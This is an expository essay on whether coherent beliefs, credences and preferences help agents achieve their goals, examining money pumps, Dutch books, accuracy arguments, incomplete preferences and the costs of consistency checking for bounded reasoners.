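# Is logical coherence necessary or sufficient for achieving one's goals?

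## What do "coherent" and "instrumentally rational" mean?

An agent is anything that has goals and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. An agent's attitudes, such as its beliefs, preferences and intentions, are coherent when they fit together according to formal rules, which philosophers and economists take from logic, probability theory and decision theory. Many of them treat coherence as central to rational thought. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig observe in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016) that researchers in psychology and economics have often equated the two.

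Most people also expect thinking rationally to help someone get more of what she wants. If both ideas are right, coherence should help an agent reach its goals. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have argued for decades about whether an agent must be coherent to achieve its goals and whether coherence is enough, partly because they use "coherent" and "rational" to mean several different things.

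### Four kinds of coherence

A set of beliefs is consistent if they could all be true together. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality* (2023), give the example of a person who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities from 0 to 1. The axioms of probability require a person's credences in a proposition and in its negation to add up to 1. Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of an incoherent agent whose credences in a proposition and its negation are 0.6 and 0.41, which add up to 1.01. So an agent can be only slightly incoherent, and it would be surprising if such a small incoherence made much difference to anyone's life.

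Preferences are transitive if, whenever an agent prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea has intransitive preferences. Whichever drink she has, she would rather have one of the others. In theory, this makes her vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to her but together leave her with her original drink and less money.

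Means-end coherence links beliefs to intentions. A person lacks it if she intends to shop for groceries today, believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), Niko Kolodny and John Brunero define a means-end incoherent agent as one who intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and refuses to fly need not be incoherent, because she may be planning to go by sea. Nor must a new doctoral student who intends to graduate already intend to submit the final paperwork, because she can form that intention later. Since the definition excludes such cases, means-end incoherence may be quite rare.

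Kolodny and Brunero list three ways to repair the incoherence in *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, a supplement to the same entry. The shopper can form the intention to cycle, give up the shopping, or stop believing that she has to cycle. All three restore coherence, but if she was right that she has to cycle, only the first gets her the groceries.

An observer can spot all these clashes without knowing anything about the agent's circumstances. Suppose a woman intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam to get in, and does not intend to take it. Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out that one can call her incoherent without knowing her chances of success, the fees, or whether she would enjoy being a doctor. Similarly, someone who believes in astrology can still be coherent. Coherence is a convenient standard because one can assess it without investigating the world,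 but this also makes it puzzling that coherence should have much to do with results.

### Full and local coherence

Full coherence requires coherence among all of an agent's attitudes, while local coherence requires it only among those in use for the inference or decision at hand. Kolodny and Brunero illustrate the difference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with a man who wants health above everything else but intends, out of habit, to have a smoke, and believes that he must light up to have one. If he then intends to light up, he is locally coherent, because his end, belief and means agree. He is not fully coherent, because his intention to smoke conflicts with his desire for health.

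Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes an experiment that also shows this gap. College students chose between two job offers, one with a salary of $31,500 and 15 days of vacation, the other with $36,500 and 5 days. Most chose the higher salary. Later they saw the $31,500 job again, next to a job with 5 days of vacation and no stated salary, and filled in the salary that would make the two equally good. Most wrote a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the job with more vacation. A student's attitudes may be coherent within each task, so the conflict appears only when someone compares her two answers.

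Kim goes further and argues that human beings cannot be fully coherent. A single set of preferences fit for every possible decision would have to cover every possible state of the world, down to the location of each particle, and nobody can form a thought that detailed. Kim compares this to asking people to consistently rank dog alarms that are too high-pitched for them to hear. The argument applies to a very strong version of full coherence, which requires an opinion on everything. A person might in principle be coherent across only the attitudes she has, though even that is far more than she needs for an everyday choice such as what to have for lunch. Arguments about whether coherence helps people achieve their goals go badly wrong when one side means full coherence and the other means local coherence.

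### Two senses of instrumental rationality

Being instrumentally rational is, roughly, taking suitable means to one's ends. This leaves open whether the means must be suitable given the facts or only given what the person believes. In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic. He mistakes petrol for gin, mixes it with tonic and drinks it.

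Williams finds it natural to say that the man had no reason to drink what was in the bottle, although he thought he had. But the man's wish for gin and his belief about the bottle explain what he did just as they would have if the belief had been true, and Williams grants that "relative to his false belief" he acted rationally. The man is therefore instrumentally rational in the subjective sense, which requires only that an agent choose what serves its goals given what it believes, whether or not the beliefs are true. He seems to fall short in the success sense, which requires an agent to use methods that reliably achieve its goals in the environment it is in.

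The success sense has advocates in psychology. Schurz and Hertwig (2019) argue in *Cognitive Success* that researchers should judge ways of thinking by their real-world results. They cite Jonathan Evans and David Over's earlier distinction between "rationality1", achieving one's goals, and "rationality2", obeying a standard such as logic or probability theory. Neither the subjective nor the success sense involves judging the goals themselves. Schurz and Hertwig note that, on a purely descriptive reading, heavy smoking would be instrumentally rational for someone who wanted lung cancer.

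The answer depends on which sense of "instrumentally rational" one uses. In the subjective sense, a choice is rational if it serves the agent's goals from the agent's own point of view, which is partly a matter of whether some of the agent's attitudes fit together. Local coherence therefore comes close to being what instrumental rationality is in this sense, and there is little need for an experiment to test whether the two go together. In the success sense, the definition doesn't guarantee any such link. Whether a choice achieves the agent's goals also depends on what the world is actually like, so the link has to be studied empirically.

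Success is an imperfect sign of a rational decision, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly. Kiesewetter and Worsnip retell a case from the philosopher John Broome in which Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. If she eats it and falls ill, she has had bad luck, and it would be harsh to call her irrational. Bad decisions can also turn out well, as when a man bets his life savings on a horse and wins. J. S. Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, whom Arkes and colleagues quote, call it "an erroneous view" to judge decisions by how things turn out. This is right as a warning about single outcomes, but it goes too far as a general rule, because it would prevent anyone from finding out whether coherence helps people achieve their goals.

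We can avoid this problem by judging a method over many uses. Eating fresh fish is a good way to get dinner wherever contamination is rare, regardless of what happened to Lois. The same test applies to Williams's case. If the petrol got into the gin bottle by a freak accident, then pouring from bottles labelled "gin" is still a sound method, and the man was unlucky. If, unknown to him, the household stores its petrol in old gin bottles and he never sniffs before he pours, his method is bad, and he will keep getting bad drinks however well his beliefs agree with one another.

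### Coherence and correspondence

Psychologists make a similar distinction for judgments. Kenneth Hammond (not the Hammond who wrote with Keeney and Raiffa) sorted research on human judgment by the standard it used. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, quotes Hammond's 1996 definitions. Coherence researchers ask whether a person's judgments are internally consistent, "irrespective of whether the judgment is empirically accurate". Correspondence researchers ask whether the judgments are accurate, and rarely care whether the process behind them follows any approved model. Hammond thought this difference explained why coherence researchers often see people as incompetent while correspondence researchers see them as well adapted to their surroundings.

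A judgment can meet one standard and fail the other. In *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (2009), Dunwoody borrows an example from the psychologist Jonathan Baron in which someone gives a tossed coin a 0.90 probability of landing heads and a 0.10 probability of landing tails. The two probabilities add up to 1, as coherence requires, but they are far off for any ordinary coin.

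Hammond had accuracy in mind, but later writers stretched "correspondence" to include speed, economy of effort and even reproductive success. Polonioli (2015) complains that the word's meaning is no longer clear and prefers to contrast "rule-based" with "goal-based" rationality. Dunwoody proposes adding the attainment of goals as a third standard. The complaint is fair, but the broad use, on which correspondence is fit between an agent's judgments or choices and the world, is workable if writers always say whether they are measuring accuracy or success. A less accurate judgment can be more successful. Dunwoody cites Martie Haselton and David Buss, who argued that men may do better at finding partners if they overestimate how many women are interested in them, because a missed chance harms their reproductive success more than a rejection does.

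Examples like this one are common in discussions of "useful irrationality", but they are evidence only that success does not always require accurate beliefs. The man who overrates his appeal has a false belief, but nothing in the story makes him incoherent. He believes that women like him, so he expects a welcome and walks over to introduce himself. An inconsistent set of beliefs must include at least one false belief, but a set can be consistent even if every belief in it is false. Evidence that success does not require coherence would have to come from an agent whose attitudes conflict with one another and who does well anyway.

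### What "necessary" and "sufficient" would claim

An agent is "effective", as used here, if it reliably achieves its goals. Coherence is necessary for achieving one's goals if every effective agent is coherent, and sufficient if every coherent agent is effective. The two properties give four combinations: coherent and effective, coherent but ineffective, incoherent but effective, and incoherent and ineffective.

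| | Effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | The shopper believes that she must cycle to the shop, intends to, and comes home with groceries. | The man pours from the household's gin bottles, which hold petrol. |
| **Incoherent** | A doctor is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and 1% sure that it does not, and prescribes the right drugs. | The shopper intends to buy groceries, believes that she must cycle, and never forms the intention to do so. |

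The doctor's credences come from Arkes and colleagues, who point out that these credences are close to the facts and would lead to the right treatment, even though they add up to more than 100%.

The petrol example shows that someone can be coherent and still fail to achieve their goals, and few people would claim that coherence alone is sufficient. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, known for documenting incoherence in human judgment, wrote in 1974 that for judged probabilities to count as rational "internal consistency is not enough", a line that Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) use as an epigraph. The open question is how much must be added to coherence to make success follow.

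Necessity is harder to settle, because people defend at least three different claims under that name. One is the conceptual claim that being instrumentally rational just is being coherent. Kim attributes a version of it to standard decision theory, on which a decision maker is instrumentally rational if and only if her preferences in the decision at hand are coherent. Kim rejects this claim, and *Rationality is not coherence* (Heinzelmann, 2024) disputes the broader view that rationality is a matter of coherence among mental states. Counting successes and failures could not settle this dispute, because it is about what rationality is.

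A bolder claim is that no incoherent agent can succeed, which one clear counterexample would refute. The claim is almost certainly false if it requires full coherence, because people with some conflicting attitudes still manage to buy groceries. It is much more plausible if it requires only local coherence. For example, a shopper who never intends the means she believes necessary for getting groceries will get them only if someone else does the shopping.

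The third claim, a statistical one, is that coherence helps on average, or P(effective | coherent) > P(effective | incoherent). Since both properties come in degrees, a more general version is that more coherent agents tend to be more effective. One exception, such as the doctor with the odd credences, doesn't refute this claim. Testing it requires measuring both properties in many agents, and Dunwoody found few studies that had done so. In a golf-putting task, a measure of consistency correlated at 0.676 with accuracy, though a steady putting stroke is only loosely related to consistent belief. Experts on sexually transmitted infections made some risk estimates that were close to the facts and others that were badly incoherent. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether coherence produces success or whether care and intelligence produce both.

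## Why would incoherence cost an agent its goals?

Three well-known arguments support the idea that coherence itself helps agents succeed, rather than merely accompanying care and intelligence. In the money pump, an agent with intransitive preferences pays for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start. In the Dutch book, an agent whose credences break the axioms of probability accepts bets that together lose money whatever happens. In the accuracy argument, the same credences are further from the truth than they needed to be. Each argument is meant to derive a loss from incoherence alone, whatever the agent's surroundings, so its strength depends heavily on the assumptions that connect the agent's attitudes to the loss.

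### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and $1. The agent prefers C to A, so it pays. It also prefers B to C and A to B, so it pays another $1 to trade C for B and a third to trade B for A. It now has A again and $3 less. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle and take another $3 each time.

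Such preferences can arise naturally. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers the more prestigious post when two posts are one rank and $500 apart, but the better-paid one when they are two ranks and $1,000 apart. So he prefers full professor to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. A corrupt dean charges him $20 for each switch, and after three switches he has his original contract and $60 less. His attitudes are locally coherent at every switch and conflict only across all three. So if the money pump works, it is an argument for more than local coherence.

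The argument assumes that a trader makes the right offers in the right order and that the agent will pay something to trade at every step. The second assumption is reasonable if the payments are small enough, since someone who prefers C to A should give up at least a cent for it. The agent must also judge each offer as if it were the last, and A must be the same thing at the end as it was at the beginning.

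An agent that knows which trades it will be offered can avoid being pumped. It can see that if it ever holds B, it will pay to return to A. So when the trader offers B for C, accepting would leave it with A and $3 less, while refusing would leave it with C and only $1 less. The agent prefers C, so it refuses. It can also foresee this refusal when it is offered the first trade, so it pays $1 for C, which it prefers to A, and stops there. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes this escape and then a different pump that defeats it, in which the trader keeps making offers after the agent refuses.

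Reasoning backwards from the last offer is also open to objection, because it usually requires the agent to trust its future rationality even after it has acted irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point this out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, and avoid it by using problems in which the recommended choice always ends the dealings.

In Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, an agent has A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader first asks for $1 to go away. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if it refuses that too, C for A. Accepting any offer ends the trading. The agent would accept the last offer, because it prefers C to A. It would therefore accept the offer of B, since refusing would leave it with C. The agent could keep A for free by refusing all three offers, but it knows that if it doesn't pay, it will trade A for B. It prefers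 A to B even with a dollar less, so it pays the trader to keep itself from making that trade.

The agent could also keep A if it resolved at the start to refuse every trade and stuck to that plan. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the formal arguments rule this out by assumption. Gustafsson does assume, for most of his argument, that only the options still open should matter to a choice. A resolute agent would have to turn down C even though it prefers C to what it has. It would keep its dollar only by not acting on one of the preferences in the cycle, so its behavior would be more coherent than its preferences.

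Even if the money pump works, it shows only that the agent can be exploited. Gustafsson says that his argument doesn't aim to show that "cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects". He holds that if a combination of preferences would force a person to act irrationally in even one possible situation, however unlikely, then that combination is irrational everywhere. This may be right about rationality, but someone who wants to know whether intransitive preferences will make her lose her house or career needs to know how often such situations arise. Experiments on arbitrage can help show this.

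### The Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The idea goes back to a passing remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. If its credences set the prices it will accept, it will pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells it both bets, the agent pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

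| | p is true | p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on p, bought for $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Bet on not-p, bought for $0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, and pays $0.60 for a $1 bet on each. Each bet looks fair to the agent when considered alone, because 0.6 × $0.40 − 0.4 × $0.60 = 0, but together they cost $1.20 and return exactly $1. The loss is the amount by which the sum of the credences exceeds 1, multiplied by the stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example in which both credences are 0.51 and the agent loses 2 cents. An agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.41 would lose one cent per dollar staked, which is trivial for most purposes but comes to $10,000 if the agent lets the bookmaker set the stake at $1 million. If the credences add up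 to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the bets from the agent instead of selling them.

Conversely, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets at prices that obey the axioms can guarantee a loss. This strengthens the argument, since coherence would be a poor remedy if it left people just as exposed. But coherence protects only against losses that are certain in advance. A coherent person who gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads will pay 90 cents for a bet on heads that is worth 50 cents on average. She loses 40 cents on average, twice what the incoherent agent loses on its pair of bets.

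The obvious objection is that people can refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Dutch Book Arguments* accepts this and adds that an incoherent agent may never meet a clever bookmaker. With luck, the agent might even profit. If it regards $0.60 as a fair price for each bet, it should be as willing to sell at that price as to buy. If it sells both bets, it collects $1.20, pays out $1, and makes $0.20 whatever the weather. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book".

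Hájek also explains why the two possibilities don't cancel out. A sensible agent accepts favourable bets as well as fair ones, so someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would sell those same bets for $0.60 each, because she thinks each is worth only $0.50. She makes the same sure profit. Incoherence therefore exposes an agent to sure losses without offering any sure gain that a coherent agent would miss.

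A bookmaker can't refuse bets as easily as some people can, because she has to post prices and let customers choose which side to take. If she must accept bets from customers who are trying to make money, incoherent prices can ruin her. But she only needs her prices to be coherent, and her private beliefs could differ from them. Suppose she has to price a bet that pays $1 if a complicated statement of logic is true. The statement is either provably true or provably false, but she has no idea which. At any price strictly between $0 and $1, a customer who has worked out the answer can make a sure profit. She can prevent this only by guessing the answer and quoting $0 or $1. Yet 50% confidence is a much more reasonable response to her ignorance than certainty, and a reasoner with limited time will often be in her position.

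### The accuracy argument

The accuracy argument, which the philosopher James M. Joyce published in 1998, doesn't involve bets. It gives true propositions the value 1 and false ones the value 0, and measures how far a person's credences are from those values, commonly by squared error. If it rains, the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has an error of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it doesn't rain, the two terms swap and the total is the same. The coherent credences 0.5 and 0.5 are closer to the truth whether or not it rains, with an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

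Geometry shows why this always happens. On a graph of the credence in p against the credence in not-p, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent the two ways the world could be, and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line. Moving it to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both ends. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared error falls by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. In general, if the two credences add up to 1 + e, theeror falls by e²/2. For credences of 0.6 and 0.41, that is only 0.00005, so slight incoherence barely reduces accuracy.

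The argument depends on how one measures error. If one adds up the plain distances instead of their squares, both pairs score 1 and the advantage disappears. Philosophers have a good reason to avoid plain distance, though, because it rewards people for misstating their opinions. A person who is 60% sure of rain and wants to minimize her expected distance from the truth should report that she is 100% sure. Most philosophers now use strictly proper scoring rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in a supplement on measuring accuracy. Under these rules, which include squared error, people expect their actual credences to score better than any others.

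Even with squared error, a coherent person can be less accurate than an incoherent one. The argument shows that for every incoherent pair of credences, some coherent pair beats it, but many other coherent pairs are very inaccurate. Someone with coherent credences of 0.9 in heads and 0.1 in tails has an error of 1.62 when the coin lands tails. Over many tosses of a fair coin, her average error is 0.82, compared with 0.52 for someone with incoherent credences of 0.6 in each.

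The argument also doesn't rule out every inconsistent set of full beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a scoring system in which a false belief does more harm than a true belief does good. Say a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 2. Someone who believes two contradictory claims scores −1 at best, so she would do better to suspend judgment on both and score 0. But suppose she believes of each ticket in a 100-ticket lottery that it will lose, while one ticket has to win. Her 100 beliefs can't all be true, but 99 of them are, so she is certain to score 97. If she gave up all these beliefs to be consistent, she would score 0.

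### Does all behaviour fit some utility function?

All these arguments need a fixed description of what the agent is choosing or betting on. Without one, apparent incoherence is easy to explain away. Gustafsson discusses someone who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, go to Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences look cyclic, but he may feel like a coward if he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Then "staying at home" covers two outcomes, one with that feeling and one without, and his preferences are transitive.

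AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes an argument by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that extends this point to all behaviour. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Whatever an agent has done, some utility function ranks that exact history highest, so the agent's behaviour maximizes it. The agent that paid $3 to go from A back to A may enjoy swapping things. Shah was answering people who thought that advanced AI would have to pursue goals because it would be coherent. A creature that lies on the ground and twitches doesn't seem to be pursuing anything, but its behaviour is coherent if those twitches are what it wants.

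Shah's argument is logically correct. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, calls it "technically sound" but maintains that it misses something important. If coherence is compatible with any behaviour, an observer can't infer success, or even effort, from coherence alone. It would also be hard to see how incoherence could ever make anyone worse at achieving their goals.

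Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that inventing a utility function for an agent doesn't show that the agent has it. In her example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that seems no better than the $5 one. The assistant may have wanted that exact sequence of deals, but if it actually wants a good membership and more money for the user, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards.

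That waste gives the assistant a reason to change, if it can notice and correct the problem. It also gives the developers a reason to fix the assistant, and gives less wasteful competitors an advantage. Grace argues that coherence arguments can be informative without excluding any behaviour, because a pressure towards coherence "just has to change the probabilities of behaviors". She compares an incoherent agent to a company that rotates among three chief executives with different priorities, so it expands into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its main business the next.

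Grace's argument supports the statistical claim that coherence helps on average, but it doesn't establish by how much. She grants that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and that hundreds of thousands of years of it haven't made humans coherent. An agent also has little reason to keep removing inconsistencies once that takes more resources than the inconsistencies waste.

### Losses without a trader

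An agent with circular preferences can lose money even when nobody is trying to exploit it. This matters because many people who hear about money pumps reply that nobody is trying to pump them, and that they would notice after a round or two. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. She will spend a lot of money on taxis, even though each driver just takes her where she asks to go.

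John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) turns this idea into mathematics. An agent moves from state to state for a fixed number of steps. It knows where it is and where every move leads, and it cares only about the state it reaches at the end. The value of an earlier state is then the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from it:

V(state now) = the highest V(next state) among the states within reach.

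Suppose that at some step the agent can go to either X or Y from two different places, and it goes to X from one and Y from the other. Each choice is best only if the chosen state is worth at least as much as the alternative, so both can be best only if X and Y are worth the same. Wentworth and Lorell trace these equalities forward to the final states. If the agent's inconsistent choices link all the final states together, its choices can be optimal only if all those states are equally valuable. The agent would then have nothing to aim for. If it does value some final states more than others, then from at least some starting points it ends up with less than it could have had, even if nobody offers it a trade.

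This also partly answers Shah. He is right that any behaviour would be optimal if the agent could value each step along the way. The theorem rules out some behaviour because Wentworth and Lorell fix in advance what the agent can value. This is reasonable for many human goals. Someone buying groceries or trying to get a degree mostly cares about the result, so doubling back is a waste. But it is a poor description of someone taking a walk, who ends where she started and has lost nothing.

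Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because its agent faces no uncertainty. Their proof fails for an agent that doesn't know which state it is in, as real agents often don't. But they argue that the result extends to agents that are only nearly optimal. Such an agent can choose inconsistently between two states only if the two states have similar values, so it can be slightly incoherent and still do almost as well as possible.

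Their simplest example of an incoherent agent is one that can reach any state at any step but always stays where it is. If it starts in Oakland it stays in Oakland, and if it starts in San Jose it stays in San Jose. If it valued one city more than the other, staying in the less valued city would not be its best choice. Yet this agent isn't obviously losing anything. It may be unable to rank the two cities and so see no reason to move.

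### Incomplete preferences

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are incomplete if there are options it can't compare. Elliott Thornley calls this a preferential gap in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), and illustrates it with a woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, she would take the egg once a dollar was added to it. If she can't compare them, the extra dollar may make no difference.

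Thornley, a philosopher, criticized a claim he found throughout writing on AI safety, that mathematical theorems show any agent to be at risk of needless losses unless it can be described as maximizing expected utility (the average utility of a choice's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). He went through the theorems cited for this claim and found none that showed it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be described this way exactly when its preferences meet four conditions, two of which are completeness and transitivity. The theorem has nothing to do with losses. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they restrict only credences. Money-pump arguments concern both losses and preferences, but they rest on debatable assumptions, so they aren't theorems. Wentworth and Lorell's result, published the following year, doesn't show the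 claim either, because it assumes completeness by giving every final state a numerical value.

A money pump against incomplete preferences might go like this. The woman has the egg. A trader offers her the album for it, and since she doesn't prefer the egg, she may accept. He then offers her the egg back for the album and a dollar. She doesn't prefer keeping the album to having the egg and a dollar less, so she may accept again. If she makes both trades, she has the egg again but a dollar less.

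Her preferences allow her to make both trades but don't require her to make either. Thornley points out that she can protect herself by never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar. Keeping the album isn't against her preferences, so she loses nothing by following this policy. Thornley argues that an agent with this policy is immune to every money pump for completeness, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can reason backwards from them.

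Gustafsson's more elaborate money pump is meant to force agents with incomplete preferences to pay. It depends on his assumption that a choice should be based only on the options still open. Once she has given up the egg, he would say, the fact that she could have kept it is like money already spent. This has some appeal as a principle of rationality, but Thornley's policy is clearly better for an agent that wants to keep what it values, because it prevents the loss without making the agent give up anything else. Most people can also easily keep track of what they have given up.

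The same policy doesn't solve the problem for an agent with cyclic preferences. Suppose it has swapped A for C and the trader now offers B. It prefers B to C, but it also prefers A to B and has already turned A down, so the policy forbids the trade. The agent avoids the pump only by refusing something it prefers to what it has. Gustafsson's case against cycles doesn't assume completeness either. Thornley's objection therefore removes the demand for complete preferences but doesn't undermine the original money pump. This is welcome, because complete preferences would be hard for anyone to achieve. Gustafsson tries to make completeness less demanding by treating a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. But many people have compared an egg with an album, or a career in music with one in law,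 and still have no ranking.

### Is there any reason to be coherent as such?

Even if incoherence tends to make people worse at achieving their goals, coherence might matter only as a means, and a means has no value when it doesn't lead to its end. Phillips (2015), in *Instrumental Justification of Epistemic Coherence Requirements*, discusses the idea that we should have coherent beliefs because this helps us believe what is true. He imagines a mad scientist who offers someone a drug that will make her much better at deduction, on condition that she believes both that seven is prime and that it isn't. She would gain many true beliefs, so it seems that she should accept if she values coherence only for the sake of truth. Phillips thinks the idea can survive such cases if we restrict which states of mind count as alternatives open to her, but in practice the incoherent option serves her better.

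Niko Kolodny, who co-wrote the encyclopedia entry with the shopper and her bike, takes the more radical view that there is no separate reason to be coherent. People have reasons for particular beliefs and intentions, such as evidence for a belief or the value of an end. When two attitudes clash, at least one of them usually lacks such support. If someone believes both that the shop is open and that it is closed, her evidence can't adequately support both beliefs. On Kolodny's view, her only fault is holding a belief that her evidence doesn't support, and the clash is a sign of that fault.

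This explains why restoring coherence can make things worse. Take the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and suppose that it rains on 60% of days like this one. Lowering either credence to 0.4 would make the agent coherent and protect it from a Dutch book. Lowering its credence in no rain would reduce its average squared error from 0.52 to 0.48, but lowering its credence in rain would raise that error to 0.56. Similarly, the shopper with the bike can restore coherence by giving up her groceries.

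Kolodny's view fits the three arguments fairly well. The accuracy argument shows that some coherent pair of credences would be an improvement, but the agent still needs evidence about the weather to know whether it could do better than 0.5 and 0.5. The money pump shows that at least one of three preferences will cause trouble, but not which one to change. Noticing incoherence is still useful, just as it is useful for an accountant to notice that a set of accounts doesn't balance. She then knows there is a mistake somewhere. She could make the columns agree by altering any figure, but to correct the accounts she has to go back to the receipts.

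The view is less convincing for some conflicts between intentions. Suppose a woman has equally good reasons to go to a concert and to a film on the same evening. Her reasons would support an intention to do either. If she intends to do both, knowing that they overlap, it is hard to say which intention lacks support. Yet something has plainly gone wrong, and she will probably pay for a ticket she doesn't use.

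## Can a limited reasoner do better by being less coherent?

Someone who has planned a concert and a film for the same evening can find the mistake by checking a calendar. Most inconsistencies are harder to find, because the conflicting attitudes may never come to mind together. A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power, and whatever it uses to find and remove incoherence is unavailable for pursuing its goals. So it may do better to leave some incoherence alone, even if incoherence is always a defect. A stronger claim is that the ways of thinking that serve a bounded agent best are often ones that produce incoherence.

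### The cost of checking

Suppose someone knows 150 people and has 20 beliefs about each, or 3,000 in all. Since n beliefs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, she would have to compare 4,498,500 pairs to make sure that no two beliefs conflict. At one second per pair, this would take about 1,250 hours, or 156 eight-hour workdays. Arkes and colleagues, who give this example, say it would take over six years, which would be about right at ten seconds per pair. They also call the growth in pairs exponential, but doubling the number of beliefs only roughly quadruples the pairs. Still, 156 workdays is far too long to spend checking beliefs about acquaintances, many of which would change before she finished.

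She could check only the beliefs that matter for the decision at hand. If she is choosing between two acquaintances and has 40 relevant beliefs, comparing all 780 pairs takes 13 minutes. Arkes and colleagues object that she would first have to go through all her beliefs to find the relevant ones. This is a fair objection to any method that guarantees she will miss nothing. But she can remember many relevant beliefs without a deliberate search and accept the risk of missing some.

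Even checking every pair of beliefs isn't enough. Any two of the three beliefs held by the self-styled great cook who overcooked his eggs can be true together, but all three can't. To be sure that a set of beliefs is consistent, one has to find a way for all of them to be true together. The most direct method is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic propositions involved. One proposition gives two cases, and each further proposition doubles the number. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used this doubling in the 1980s to argue that no realistic agent could check all its beliefs for consistency. A computer that examined a billion cases per second would need about 36 years for 60 propositions and about 40 trillion years for 100.

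These figures describe the crudest method. Computers have shortcuts that work well on many sets of beliefs, but no known method is fast for every set. Arkes and colleagues cite similar results for networks of probabilities, where even approximate answers can take impossibly long in the worst cases. Kim argues that nobody can have preferences about every possible state of the world. A person might still, by luck, be coherent across the attitudes she actually has, but she could hardly ever make sure of it. An agent could make checking quick by having very few beliefs, but then it would know too little to achieve much.

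### The preface paradox

Some inconsistencies seem worth keeping even after one has found them. The philosopher David Makinson described an example in 1965, now known as the preface paradox. An author has carefully checked every claim in her book and believes each one. But she has found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. Her beliefs can't all be true, because if every claim in the book is true, the preface is wrong. Yet she has good evidence for each belief, and it would be arrogant of her to say that she had made no mistakes.

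Suppose a book makes 300 claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the author should be 99% confident in each claim and about 95% confident that the book contains an error. These credences obey the axioms of probability. She becomes inconsistent only if she simply believes whatever she is highly confident of, because she then believes every claim in the book and also believes that at least one of them is false.

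Some philosophers conclude that she shouldn't believe the claims outright, and should only be very confident in them. This keeps her consistent, but the same reasoning applies to most of what people think, so they would have to give up outright belief in almost everything. The other ways to become consistent are no better. If she drops the preface, she loses her reason to hire a fact-checker. If she drops all 300 claims, she has no book. Dropping a single claim would also make her consistent, because that claim might be the only false one. But she has no idea which one to drop, so she would have a 99% chance of giving up a truth.

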